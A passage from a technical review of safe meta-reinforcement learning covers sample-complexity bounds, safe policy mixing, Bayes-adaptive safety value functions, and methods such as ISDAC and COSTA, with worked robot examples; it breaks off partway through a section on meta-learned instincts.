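The first two terms are the largest gaps, over all states and actions, between the two tasks' reward functions and between their cost functions. The third is the total variation distance between their starting-state distributions, and the fourth is the largest such distance between their next-state distributions for any state and action. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a robot slips with probability 0.10 on one floor and 0.15 on another, and nothing else differs,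 the two tasks are 0.05 apart.

In this framework, each step has a safety score between −1 and 1. A policy's safety margin is the expected discounted total of these scores, and the policy is feasible if its margin is at least zero.

Suppose two tasks are $\varepsilon$ apart, with the same starting states, and the agent runs the same policy on both. The next-state probabilities overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so runs on the two tasks can be paired so that they separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. After $t$ steps, a pair has separated with probability at most $t\varepsilon$. The safety scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ before the runs separate and by at most 2 afterwards. The expected difference at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon + 2t\varepsilon$, and the discounted sum is

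$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\varepsilon+2t\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]=\varepsilon L.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, $L = 10 + 180 = 190$, so a policy's margin can change by up to 0.19 between tasks that are 0.001 apart. Different starting states could increase this change by as much as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\varepsilon$ here. Ni and Kamgarpour's $L$ omits this term, so the bound strictly holds only for tasks that start the same way.

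The large constant is close to the best possible when the difference between tasks is small. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact worst case for rewards between 0 and 1. They compare a task in which the agent stays in a rewarding state forever with one in which it has a small chance at each step of moving to a worthless state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the linear bound for such rewards is 0.1 and the exact worst case is 0.099. The linear bound is loose only for larger differences, such as $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where it is 10 and the exact value is about 5.3.

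### Building the library

The approach extends an algorithm from *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) that collects candidate policies during training and eliminates the unsuitable ones on the new task. The original algorithm has no cost limits.

Ni and Kamgarpour's version draws a large sample of tasks, then picks representatives one at a time. The first is the task with the most sampled tasks within distance $\varepsilon$. The algorithm sets those neighbours aside, picks the task with the most neighbours among the rest, and continues until at most a fraction $3\delta$ of the sample remains. If the sample is too small for the number of representatives, the algorithm doubles the sample size and starts again.

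The number of representatives depends on the *covering number* $\mathcal C_\varepsilon(\mathcal D,\delta)$ of the task distribution $\mathcal D$. This is the smallest number of tasks such that a randomly drawn task lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose tasks differ only in the probability of slipping, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each representative covers an interval of width 0.02, so 25 tasks cover the range. If the cost of a step also varies over a range of 0.5, covering every combination takes $25^2 = 625$ tasks. The selection procedure may pick more tasks than the minimum, by a factor of about $\ln(1/\delta)$.

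For each representative, the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in the simulator and records its expected reward and margin. It also finds the safe policy $\pi_s$, which has a margin of at least $\xi$ on every representative, and records its reward and margin on each one. On a new task within $\varepsilon$ of a representative, the rewards and margins recorded for that representative predict the true values to within $\varepsilon L$, and the safe policy still has a margin of at least $\xi - \varepsilon L$.

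### Mixing in a better policy

On the new task, the agent selects the library policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate, $\pi_l$. The candidate may be unsafe there, so the agent runs the mixture

$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s+\alpha\,\pi_l .$$

Before each episode, the agent chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise the safe policy, then follows that policy to the end. The mixture's expected reward and margin are therefore weighted averages of the two policies' values. Choosing again at every step would not have this effect. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, a robot that switches between them could drive straight into it.

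The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero, so at first the agent runs only the safe policy. After $n$ episodes with the current mixture, it compares the average reward and safety total with the predictions. It discards the candidate if either differs from its prediction by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}}+\varepsilon(L+1),$$

where $K$ is the total number of episodes planned. The first term allows for chance. The second allows for the distance between the new task and the representative, and for the error from cutting episodes off at a finite length.

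The agent can sometimes reject a candidate without running it. Suppose the safe policy earned 3.5 on the candidate's representative task but averages 2.6 on the new one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1/1538$, $K$ = 10 million and $\delta = 0.001$, this gap of 0.9 lets the agent discard the candidate after about 8,100 episodes. The agent then moves on to the policy with the next highest predicted reward and resets $\alpha$ to zero.

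The agent raises $\alpha$ if it has not ruled out the candidate by the time the chance term falls to a quarter of the mixture's predicted margin. For a margin of 1, the chance term falls that far after about 78,000 episodes.

The size of the first increase follows from what the agent knows by then. The safety theorem requires $(8L+18)\varepsilon \le \xi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\xi = 1$, this means $\varepsilon \le 1/1538$, or about 0.00065. At the largest allowed $\varepsilon$, and with a predicted margin of 1, the check shows that the safe policy's true margin is at least $0.5 - \varepsilon(L+2) \approx 0.375$. The agent has not run the candidate, so it must allow for a score of −1 at every step, which adds up to −10. The mixture is certain to be feasible if

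$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.375-10\,\alpha\ \ge\ 0,$$

so the first weight is $0.375/10.375$, or about 3.6%.

Later increases use the observed margin of the mixture. If $v_s$ is the safe policy's predicted margin, the rule is

$$\alpha_{m+1}=\alpha_m\,\frac{3v_s}{(2+\alpha_m)\,v_s+(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the second weight is 1.18 times the first, while the safety argument would have allowed a factor of 1.28. The weights level off at $1-(4L+9)\varepsilon/v_s$, so the accuracy of the library determines how far the agent can move away from the safe policy:

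| Number of increases | Weight on the candidate, $\varepsilon = 1/1538$ | Weight on the candidate, $\varepsilon = 1/15380$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 7% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 58% |
| 20 | 36% | 94% |
| Upper limit | 50% | 95% |

The speed of convergence depends on a constant, $C_l$, which the main text of the January 2026 version gives as $\frac23+\frac{4L+9}{3v_s}$. In the example this equals 257, which would make the weights shrink towards zero. The formula appears to be missing a factor of $\varepsilon$. The appendix of the same version has

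$$C_l=\frac{2v_s+(4L+9)\varepsilon}{3v_s},$$

which equals 5/6 here and agrees with the update rule above.

Checks need more episodes as the candidate's weight in the mixture rises. If the candidate's cost is exactly at the limit, a weight of 50% halves the mixture's margin, so the next check takes four times as many episodes, or about 310,000.

The final policy earns a high reward even if the agent never identifies its task. The candidate from the closest representative passes every check with high probability, so it stays in the library. The agent tries another candidate first only if its predicted reward is at least as high. If that candidate keeps passing the checks as its weight grows, its actual reward is close to the prediction, so the agent can keep using it.

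Choosing a policy for a whole episode also weakens the protection. At the first weight of 3.6%, the agent runs the candidate in about one episode in 28, and the candidate could be unsafe at every step of that episode. The mixture would still be feasible, because the cost limit applies only to the mixture's average cost over episodes.

### The probability that the guarantee fails

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with probability at least

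$$1-26\delta-9\delta\ln \mathcal C_\varepsilon(\mathcal D,\delta),$$

every policy that the agent runs on the new task is feasible. On the same condition, the average reward lost per episode, compared with always running the optimal policy, is at most

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\xi(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C}{K}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\right]\right),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is short for the covering number and the $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. The first term in the brackets is the price of finding a good candidate safely, and it falls as $K$ grows. The second is the price of using a library whose tasks only approximate the new one, and more episodes do not reduce it.

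A small $\delta$ is essential because, with a covering number of 100, the failure probability can be up to 67% at $\delta = 0.01$ and up to 6.7% at $\delta = 0.001$. The smaller value makes training much more demanding. The first round draws about 48 million tasks, and with 100 representatives the algorithm would have to keep doubling the sample to about 3 billion. It also compares every pair of sampled tasks. This is realistic only when tasks are trivial to compare, for example when they differ in a single known number.

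The failure probability includes the chance of drawing an unusual task. The representatives may leave up to $6\delta$ of the distribution uncovered. The proof does not apply to those tasks, and even the safe policy may be infeasible on them. With a failure probability of 6.7%, most tasks may therefore have a better than 93.3% chance of safe adaptation, while a few rare ones are unsafe from the first episode.

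### How much extra data does safety require?

Ni and Kamgarpour also analyse a version that runs each candidate directly, without the safe policy. It can exceed the limit while it tests candidates, but the first term of its average reward loss is only $\sqrt{\mathcal C/K}/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing the first terms, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the safe version needs

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi^2}$$

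times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\xi = 1$, that is 100 times as many.

Research on single tasks gives a similar ratio. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that learns one task in episodes of $H$ steps. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, $e$ the permitted loss of reward, and $\zeta$ the largest safety margin of any policy. If the final policy may exceed its budget by $e$, about $SAH^3/e^2$ episodes are enough, which matches the known minimum for learning without any cost limit. If the final policy may not exceed its budget at all, the number rises to about $SAH^5/(e^2\zeta^2)$. The ratio of the second number to the first is about $H^2/\zeta^2$, which is again 100 for episodes of ten steps and a margin of 1.

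The margin determines how precisely the agent must know its costs. A policy close to the best feasible reward often has a cost close to the budget, so a small error in the estimated cost can put it over budget. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proved that the number of samples needed for strict feasibility must scale with $1/\zeta^2$, even if the learner can try any action in any state.

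For a new task from a known family, Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs

$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal C_{\xi e(1-\gamma)^3}(\mathcal D,\delta)}{\xi^2\,e^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}\right)$$

samples. The covering number replaces the numbers of states and actions, so a large environment does not need more data if the tasks in it are similar. However, the representatives must now be within $\xi e(1-\gamma)^3$ of the tasks they cover, which is 0.0001 for $\xi = 1$, $e = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. A stricter target therefore raises the cost twice. Halving $e$ multiplies $1/e^2$ by four and also halves this distance. If tasks vary evenly in one property, the covering number doubles and the total rises eightfold. With five such properties, the total rises by a factor of 128. Halving the margin $\xi$ has the same effect.

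They also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof adapts Vaswani and colleagues' construction. A branching path leads to many gates, and behind each gate is a state where the agent stays with some probability if it takes a certain action. The tasks differ only in this probability at one gate, and only slightly, so the agent needs many samples at each gate to find out which task it is in.

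The lower bound applies even to an algorithm that may try any action in any state and needs only its final policy to be feasible. The upper bound is for an agent that keeps every policy feasible and can only run episodes from the initial state. So in the worst case, staying safe during adaptation increases the data needed to find a strictly feasible final policy by at most logarithmic factors. This depends on having the safe policy when adaptation begins.

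### When does meta-training save little data?

The lower bound holds for a specially built family, in which the number of states grows with the number of tasks. It cannot hold for every family, since an agent can always ignore the library and learn the new task from scratch, starting from the safe policy. The best bound that Ni and Kamgarpour list for doing this safely belongs to DOPE+, a 2025 algorithm that learns a model of the task:

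$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\xi^2\,e^2\,(1-\gamma)^6}\right).$$

The library has a lower bound than learning from scratch when the covering number is below $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$. On a 7×7 grid with four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, this threshold is about 96,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose representatives must be within 0.0001 of the tasks they cover, and tasks vary evenly in one property over a range of width 1. The covering number is then about 5,000, and the library's bound is about 19 times lower than the bound for learning from scratch. If a second, independent property varies over the same range, the covering number rises to 25 million, and the library's bound is about 260 times higher than the bound for learning from scratch.

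Meta-training therefore saves little data when tasks vary broadly in many ways, as Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge. It helps most when the task distribution is concentrated. For a Gaussian distribution over one property, the covering number is proportional to the standard deviation, so halving the spread roughly halves the data needed. The method is poorly suited to a robot whose friction, load and motor strength all vary widely, unless the robot's state space is so large that learning from scratch would take even more data.

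The bound for LB-SGD, an earlier method by Ni and Kamgarpour, doesn't depend on the covering number or the number of states, because the method estimates policy gradients directly. However, the bound contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{22}$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

### The grid-world experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 7×7 grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal, where it stays and earns a reward of 10 at each step. Entering an unsafe region in the third or fifth column incurs a cost of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the budget for the expected discounted cost is 1.5. Entering an unsafe region five steps after the start adds about 5.9 to the discounted cost, so a policy could do this once in a quarter of its episodes and stay within the budget.

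Tasks differ only in their noise level, the probability that a random move replaces the intended one. Each task's noise level comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. The best policy takes a short route through the fourth column, between the unsafe regions, when noise is low, and a longer route along the edge of the grid when noise is high.

This structure makes training easy. The simulator's model is fully known, so linear programming can find the optimal policies, and two tasks can be compared by their noise levels alone. The safe policy is the optimal policy for the highest noise level, 0.5.

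The experiments compared the new algorithm with the Xu–Zhu method, DOPE+ and LB-SGD on ten test tasks. Every method started from the same safe policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. The new algorithm lost roughly 50% less reward during adaptation than the best baseline. DOPE+ and LB-SGD have no training phase, so the Xu–Zhu method is the only baseline that could also benefit from earlier tasks.

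The result supports the mixing approach in a setting that suits it well, with one varying property and an obvious safe policy. It provides little evidence about whether the theorem's constants are useful in practice. Dividing the costs by 10, as the theorem's range of scores requires, reduces the budget to 0.15, so no policy can have a margin above 0.15. With $K$ = 10 million and $\delta = 0.001$, as before, the agent would run the safe policy for at least 3.5 million episodes before first increasing $\alpha$.

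## How can an agent act safely while it works out which task it is in?

Ni and Kamgarpour's agent learns about a new task from averages over thousands of episodes, but an agent that knows which tasks are possible can sometimes learn about its task from a single step. For example, if a robot's wheels slip on a floor where they should grip, it can slow down at the next step.

### The belief as part of the agent's state

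In the Bayes-adaptive approach, the agent keeps a belief $b$ that gives each possible task $i$ a probability $b(i)$. It starts from the task distribution. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, it observes the next state, the reward and the cost, together written $o$, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$b'(i) = \frac{O_i(o\mid s,a)\,b(i)}{\sum_j O_j(o\mid s,a)\,b(j)},$$

where $O_i(o\mid s,a)$ is the probability of that observation on task $i$. A task that starts at zero stays at zero, so the belief can never settle on a task that is missing from the prior.

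The physical state and the belief together form the *information state* $(s,b)$. It summarizes everything in the agent's history that matters for the next decision, so the agent can plan as if it faced an ordinary, known decision process with a larger state. Whether a physical state is safe can depend on the belief.

Suppose a delivery robot is in building A with probability 90% and in building B with probability 10%. The direct route crosses a ramp that is dry in A but icy in B, and the robot always falls if the ramp is icy. A long route avoids the ramp. The robot can also make a short detour past a window that shows whether the ramp is icy, then take the ramp in A and the long route in B.

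| Plan | Reward in A | Reward in B | Expected reward | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0 (falls) | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Long route | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Detour, then the best safe route | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 1 |

A 95% safety requirement rules out the direct route, and the detour is better than the long route. A planner that ignored future observations would not consider the detour, so it would choose the long route.

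Inconclusive evidence can also be enough. Suppose the detour instead crosses a test patch where the wheels slip with probability 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B. If they grip, the probability of B drops to $0.02/0.83 \approx 2.4\%$, and the robot may take the ramp. If they slip, it rises to $0.08/0.17 \approx 47\%$, and the robot must take the long route. The robot falls only if it is in B and its wheels grip on the patch, which has probability 0.02, so the plan is safe with probability 0.98.

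The 95% requirement applies to an average over the agent's belief about which task it is in. If B had a prior probability of 4%, the direct route would meet the requirement even though a robot in B would fall every time. The Xu–Zhu method, by contrast, requires a feasible meta-policy on every task, however rare.

### Cost budgets and other limits on risk

*Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Poupart, 2012) applies a CMDP's cost budget to this larger state. The agent knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. It tracks its *admissible cost*, the expected cost it may still incur. A step with cost $c$ changes this amount from $d$ to $(d-c)/\gamma$, so a budget of 10 becomes about 9.09 after a cost of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

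The tests used a five-state chain and a maze with flags to collect, where the agent did not know how often it would slip. On the chain, the average cost matched each budget to within statistical error. In the maze, every action used battery power except waiting at the charging station. With a budget of 18, slightly below the maximum possible cost of 20, the agent stopped to recharge between flags.

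Exact planning soon becomes impossible because there are infinitely many beliefs. In 2017, Lee, Jang and colleagues, in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, planned over a finite sample of beliefs and replaced each new belief with a nearby one from the sample. For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, they bound the resulting error in the expected reward by

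$$\frac{\gamma\,\big(\tau(1-\gamma)+1\big)}{\tau\,(1-\gamma)^3}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance to a sampled belief and $\tau$ is the safety margin of some feasible policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 10$, the bound is about 109,000 times $\varepsilon$. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the sample has to be extremely dense for the bound to be informative.

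*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) averages the possible tasks into one, which avoids planning over beliefs. It corrects the rewards so that a policy's value on the averaged task never exceeds the policy's expected value under the agent's belief about which task it is in. The resulting plans are safe but may be too cautious.

Other planners change the objective. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) maximizes the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For the delivery robot, that average is 0 on the direct route, 3 with the detour past the window and 5 on the long route. This planner would choose the long route even though the detour is equally safe, because it treats a low reward the same way as a fall.

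The method in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* infers hidden features of the dynamics, such as the mass of a pole, from the current episode. It then samples possible futures from a learned model and penalizes plans in which the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold at any step. The designer must specify in advance which states are safe. The planner updates its inference as new data arrive, but each plan assumes that the inference will stay the same, so the planner would not count the benefit of gathering information, such as by looking through a window. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a forecast of how the hidden features will change and tightens the safety constraints in advance.

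### How PEARL and VariBAD approximate the belief

An agent controlling a simulated robot with a continuous range of tasks usually has no formula for $O_i$, and could rarely compute the exact belief even if it had one. PEARL and VariBAD instead train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn the agent's experience into a probability distribution over a short vector. This *latent* vector stands for the task, and training determines what its components represent. Neither method includes a cost limit.

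Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced PEARL in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. PEARL's encoder converts each transition into a Gaussian distribution over the latent vector and multiplies these distributions together, so the order of the transitions does not matter. If each distribution has a variance of 4, the variance after 16 transitions is $4/16 = 0.25$. Repeating one transition 16 times reduces the variance by the same amount, even in a deterministic simulator where the repeats add no information, so the encoder can become overconfident.

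PEARL acts by posterior sampling. It draws one latent vector from the distribution, behaves for a whole episode as if that were the true task, and then updates the distribution. On a new task the first draw comes from the prior, as *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes. If the latent vector simply identified the building, the delivery robot would assume building A in 90% of first episodes and take the ramp. It would fall whenever it was in B but assumed A, which is 9% of first episodes. It would never take the detour to look through the window, because it would always act as if it already knew its building.

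*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole distribution over latent vectors that represent the task, for example as a mean and standard deviation. The policy can therefore act differently when it is uncertain, and can learn in training to gather information first. A recurrent network, the encoder, carries a summary of the past from step to step and updates the distribution after every transition. During meta-training, a second network, the decoder, has to predict past and future states and rewards from a vector drawn from this distribution. This trains the encoder to capture what distinguishes one task from another.

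Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two ways of exploring on a small grid with a hidden goal, in episodes of 15 steps. Posterior sampling needed six episodes to match an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD matched that agent from the third episode, and an exact Bayes-optimal agent did so from the second.

### Safety as a value function

Li and colleagues use the information state to impose a state-wise constraint. They define the safety value of an action as the probability, under the current belief, that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. The highest achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value now in terms of the value one step later:

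$$Q_h(s,b,a) = g\;\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V_h(s',b')\big], \qquad V_h(s,b) = \max_a Q_h(s,b,a).$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The agent always knows $g$ because it observes the constraint value of its current state. The average is over the possible next observations, each of which leads to a new state $s'$ and a new belief $b'$.

For the delivery robot, the direct route has a safety value of $0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 0 = 0.9$. Looking through the window leads to one of two information states. In both, the robot knows which building it is in and has a safe route, so the value is $0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 1 = 1$. The equation includes the value of information because it contains the updated belief $b'$.

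The equation has too many solutions to be a reliable basis for learning. A value of zero everywhere satisfies it, whether or not the agent can stay safe. For a robot parked permanently in a safe place, the equation reduces to $V_h = V_h$, which is true of any number. Li and colleagues therefore add a safety discount factor $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q_h(s,b,a) = g\,\Big[(1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V_h(s',b')\big]\Big].$$

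For the parked robot this becomes $V_h = (1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h V_h$, whose only solution is 1. They prove that the discounted equation always has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any estimate multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_h$. At $\gamma_h = 0.99$, about 460 repetitions reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size.

The discounted value is also the probability of staying safe in an episode that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. At $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a policy with a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step has a discounted value of about 0.91, although it will eventually violate the constraint. Distant dangers count for less, so a violation that is certain to happen 300 steps from now still leaves a value of about 0.95. For any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the true probability of permanent safety as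 $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, but learning becomes slower.

### How ISDAC works

Li and colleagues turn this theory into an algorithm called Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic, or ISDAC. An actor is a network that chooses actions, and a critic is a network that estimates their value. ISDAC has an actor and a critic for reward and another pair for safety, along with an encoder like PEARL's. At each step on a new task:

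1. The agent draws a latent vector $\xi$ from the encoder's current distribution.
2. The task actor, which aims for high reward, proposes an action.
3. The safety critic estimates the action's safety value. If this is below $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the designer sets, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead.
4. The agent adds the resulting transition to its history, which updates the encoder's distribution.

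The third step is a *safety filter*, which also operates during meta-training. The safety actor learns only to maximize the safety value. The task actor learns to maximize reward with a Lagrangian penalty for actions whose safety value is below $1-\delta$, so it should need the filter less often as training continues. All weights stay fixed at meta-test.

Even with a perfect critic, the filter would not limit the total risk to $\delta$, because it checks each action separately. Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and ten successive actions each carry an independent 5% risk of a violation. The filter allows each action, but the probability of completing all ten without a violation is only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Risk that comes purely from uncertainty about the task builds up less, because a robot that has crossed the ramp once knows that it is in building A.

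The theorems assume exact beliefs and a finite set of tasks, and they describe the ideal value function, not the trained networks. ISDAC's critic receives a single vector $\xi$ instead of a belief, and $\xi$ contains no direct measure of the encoder's uncertainty. If $\xi$ simply identified the building, the robot would draw A with probability 0.9. The critic would then give the ramp a value of 1, and the filter would let the robot cross. The critic would never output the correct value of 0.9, which would fail a 95% requirement. A trained critic may learn to be cautious about vectors that the encoder tends to produce when it is uncertain, but the method does not ensure this.

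A second gap concerns learning about the task. In the Bellman equation, the next value depends on the updated belief. The safety critic's training target instead uses the same $\xi$ for the current and the next state:

$$\hat Q_h = (1-\gamma_h)\,g + \gamma_h\,g\,Q_h(s',a',\xi),$$

where $a'$ is the safety actor's choice in the next state. The update therefore does not represent the change in belief that makes looking through the window worthwhile. Giving the critic the encoder's mean and variance, and recomputing them for the next state, would bring the algorithm closer to the theory.

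### The HalfCheetah experiments

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two families of tasks for the simulated HalfCheetah robot, with three training runs per method. The first family has only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, so the agent meets no unfamiliar task at test time. In both, the robot earns more reward the faster it runs, with a speed limit of 6.0. In the second family, the robot has to match a target speed under a fixed limit of 1.5, and there are 30 separate test tasks.

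ISDAC kept violations near zero in both families and earned competitive rewards, whereas PEARL broke the limits with or without a Lagrangian penalty. ISDAC did about as well as PEARL when the target speed was below the limit, but gave up reward to stay safe when the target was above it. Li and colleagues left out the gradient-based methods, including those of Cho and Sun and of Xu and Zhu, because they could not get satisfactory performance from them with the same amount of experience.

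These experiments do not test whether a belief improves safety, because the tasks within each family differ only in reward, not in the robot's physics or speed limit. An ordinary safety critic given only the robot's physical state would have enough information to enforce the limit. The results support the filter and the state-wise constraint, but testing the belief would require tasks with different speed limits or physics. The published curves give violations per episode, so they do not show whether the remaining violations happened early, when the agent had the least information about its task.

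### When the inference is wrong

Stronger evidence that beliefs help with safety comes from research on robots that interact with people. *Deception Game* (2023) introduced a safety analysis that covers physical states and beliefs together. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) examined how a safety filter based on this kind of analysis performs when the inference is unreliable. In Hu's simulation, a car meets a person crossing a road and has to infer whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, and which of nine destinations they are heading for.

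The filter ignores any hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold and protects the car against the worst action possible under the remaining hypotheses. In the delivery example, a filter with a 5% threshold would still consider building B and rule out the ramp, while one with a 20% threshold would ignore B and allow the ramp. ISDAC averages over the possible tasks instead.

Over 1,000 trials against a simulated person trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its drive in 99.8%. A filter that used only the physical state stayed safe in 77.7% and completed the drive in 37.6%. It had to guard against every type of person at all times, which made it less safe and much slower. The simulated person also learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain about the person's type.

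Most of the remaining failures came from wrong inferences. In 475 of a separate set of 20,000 trials, the person did something the car had ruled out, and 338 of these trials (71%) ended unsafely. When the inference was right, 100 of 19,525 trials (0.5%) did. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would hold. In the roughly 5% of situations where the classifier predicts a failure, the car hands control to a person or a more cautious backup instead of relying on the filter. In 20,000 trials from the accepted situations, 107 ended unsafely, compared with 438 in the earlier set.

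Counting failures also gives a statistical guarantee. With 99.999% confidence, the car stays safe in at least 99.2% of runs that start in situations the classifier accepts, compared with 97.3% without the classifier. This method, called *conformal prediction*, does not assume that the car's inference is correct. But the guarantee covers only encounters like the simulated ones, so the car could fail more often around a person who behaves differently.

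### COSTA: inferring costs from recorded data

An encoder can also be wrong because of its training data. Guan and colleagues study tasks that share physics and rewards but differ in where the agent incurs costs. The agent learns from recorded data and has to recognize its task online, which can be harder when the data is a good record of safe behaviour on each task.

Suppose a robot can take two corridors, and the left is safe on task 1 and the right on task 2. Safe policies collected the training data, so the data for each task come only from its safe corridor. An encoder trained on these data can then distinguish the tasks by position alone and ignore the costs. At test time, if the robot is on task 2 and explores the left corridor, it incurs costs, but the encoder still mistakes the task for task 1 and the robot stays in that corridor. Researchers call this problem *MDP ambiguity*.

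Guan and colleagues' method, COSTA, breaks the link between position and task by changing the cost labels in the data. For each training task, it first learns a model that predicts whether a transition incurs a cost. For each recorded sequence from task 1, it then builds two comparison sequences with altered cost labels:

| Altered sequence | States and actions | Costs | Where its latent vector should be |
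|---|---|---|---|
| Negative example | From task 1 | As predicted for task 2 | Far from the original |
| Positive example | From task 2 | As predicted for task 1 | Close to the original |

If $z$, $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the latent vectors for the original, the positive example and the negative example, the encoder minimizes the contrastive loss

$$\|z - z_+\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\|z - z_-\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

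where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An encoder that looked only at positions would give the original and the negative example the same vector, and the second term would be very large. COSTA adds one loss that separates the original recordings of different tasks and another that requires the latent vector to predict costs.

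The relabelling depends on the cost models. In the corridor example, the model for task 1 has no data from the right corridor, yet it is used to label the transitions there. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that large errors in these models produce poor negative examples, and they adjust the weight of the contrastive loss to allow for this.

On a new task, COSTA runs the policy with each of its stored latent vectors, up to ten per training task. It ends an episode as soon as the total cost exceeds the budget by a set allowance. Episodes that earn at least a minimum reward and stay within the budget, or only slightly above it, rank highest, in order of reward. Episodes that go further over budget come next, lowest cost first, and episodes below the minimum reward come last. For example, with a budget of 10 and a minimum reward of 100, an episode with a reward of 800 and a cost of 6 ranks above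 one with a reward of 950 and a cost of 14, which ranks above one with a reward of 40 and no cost. The encoder then uses the top-ranked episodes to produce the latent vector that the policy uses from then on.

Guan and colleagues compared COSTA with PEARL, FOCAL, CORRO and IDAQ in six simulated environments with five random seeds. They built every method on the same offline safe learning algorithm. One version of FOCAL received the identity of the test task. The costs below are relative to a limit of 1.

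| Method | Average reward after adaptation | Average cost after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| COSTA | 689 | 0.45 |
| FOCAL with the task's identity | 637 | 0.53 |
| IDAQ | 583 | 2.58 |
| FOCAL | 593 | 3.86 |
| PEARL | 611 | 4.66 |
| CORRO | 599 | 5.42 |

Only COSTA and the version of FOCAL that knew the task met the cost limit in all six environments. This suggests that most of the violations by the other version of FOCAL, which had to infer the task, came from misidentifying it. In one environment, a four-legged robot trained with FOCAL had a cost of 0.11 when it knew its task and 5.42 when it had to infer it.

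Both parts of COSTA helped prevent violations in an environment where HalfCheetah had to stay on a roadway. The full method had none, but the average cost rose to 5.21 without the contrastive loss and to 5.60 when posterior sampling replaced the stored latent vectors.

The test is easier than meeting a new task, because the test tasks appear to come from the training set with their identities hidden. COSTA's search also works best when one of the stored vectors suits the new task. The search does not provide anytime safety, because many of the trial episodes use vectors meant for other tasks, and each can use up the whole budget and the allowance before it ends. With ten training tasks and five vectors for each, the agent would run 50 trial episodes before settling on a policy, and the table includes only the costs incurred afterwards.

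## Can safety be learned in a module separate from the adapting policy?

COSTA keeps a robot within its cost limit only once it has recognized the task. Another approach separates safety from the part of the agent that adapts. One network, the policy, learns each new task from its rewards. A second network, trained beforehand, corrects dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. The safety filter in Li and colleagues' ISDAC works this way. The approach suits tasks with different goals but the same dangers.

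### Instincts that evolve across tasks

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, modelled the second network on animal instincts, such as a rat's unlearned avoidance of a compound in carnivore urine. The policy network and the instinct network receive the same sensor readings. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action $a_p$, which includes random noise for exploration.
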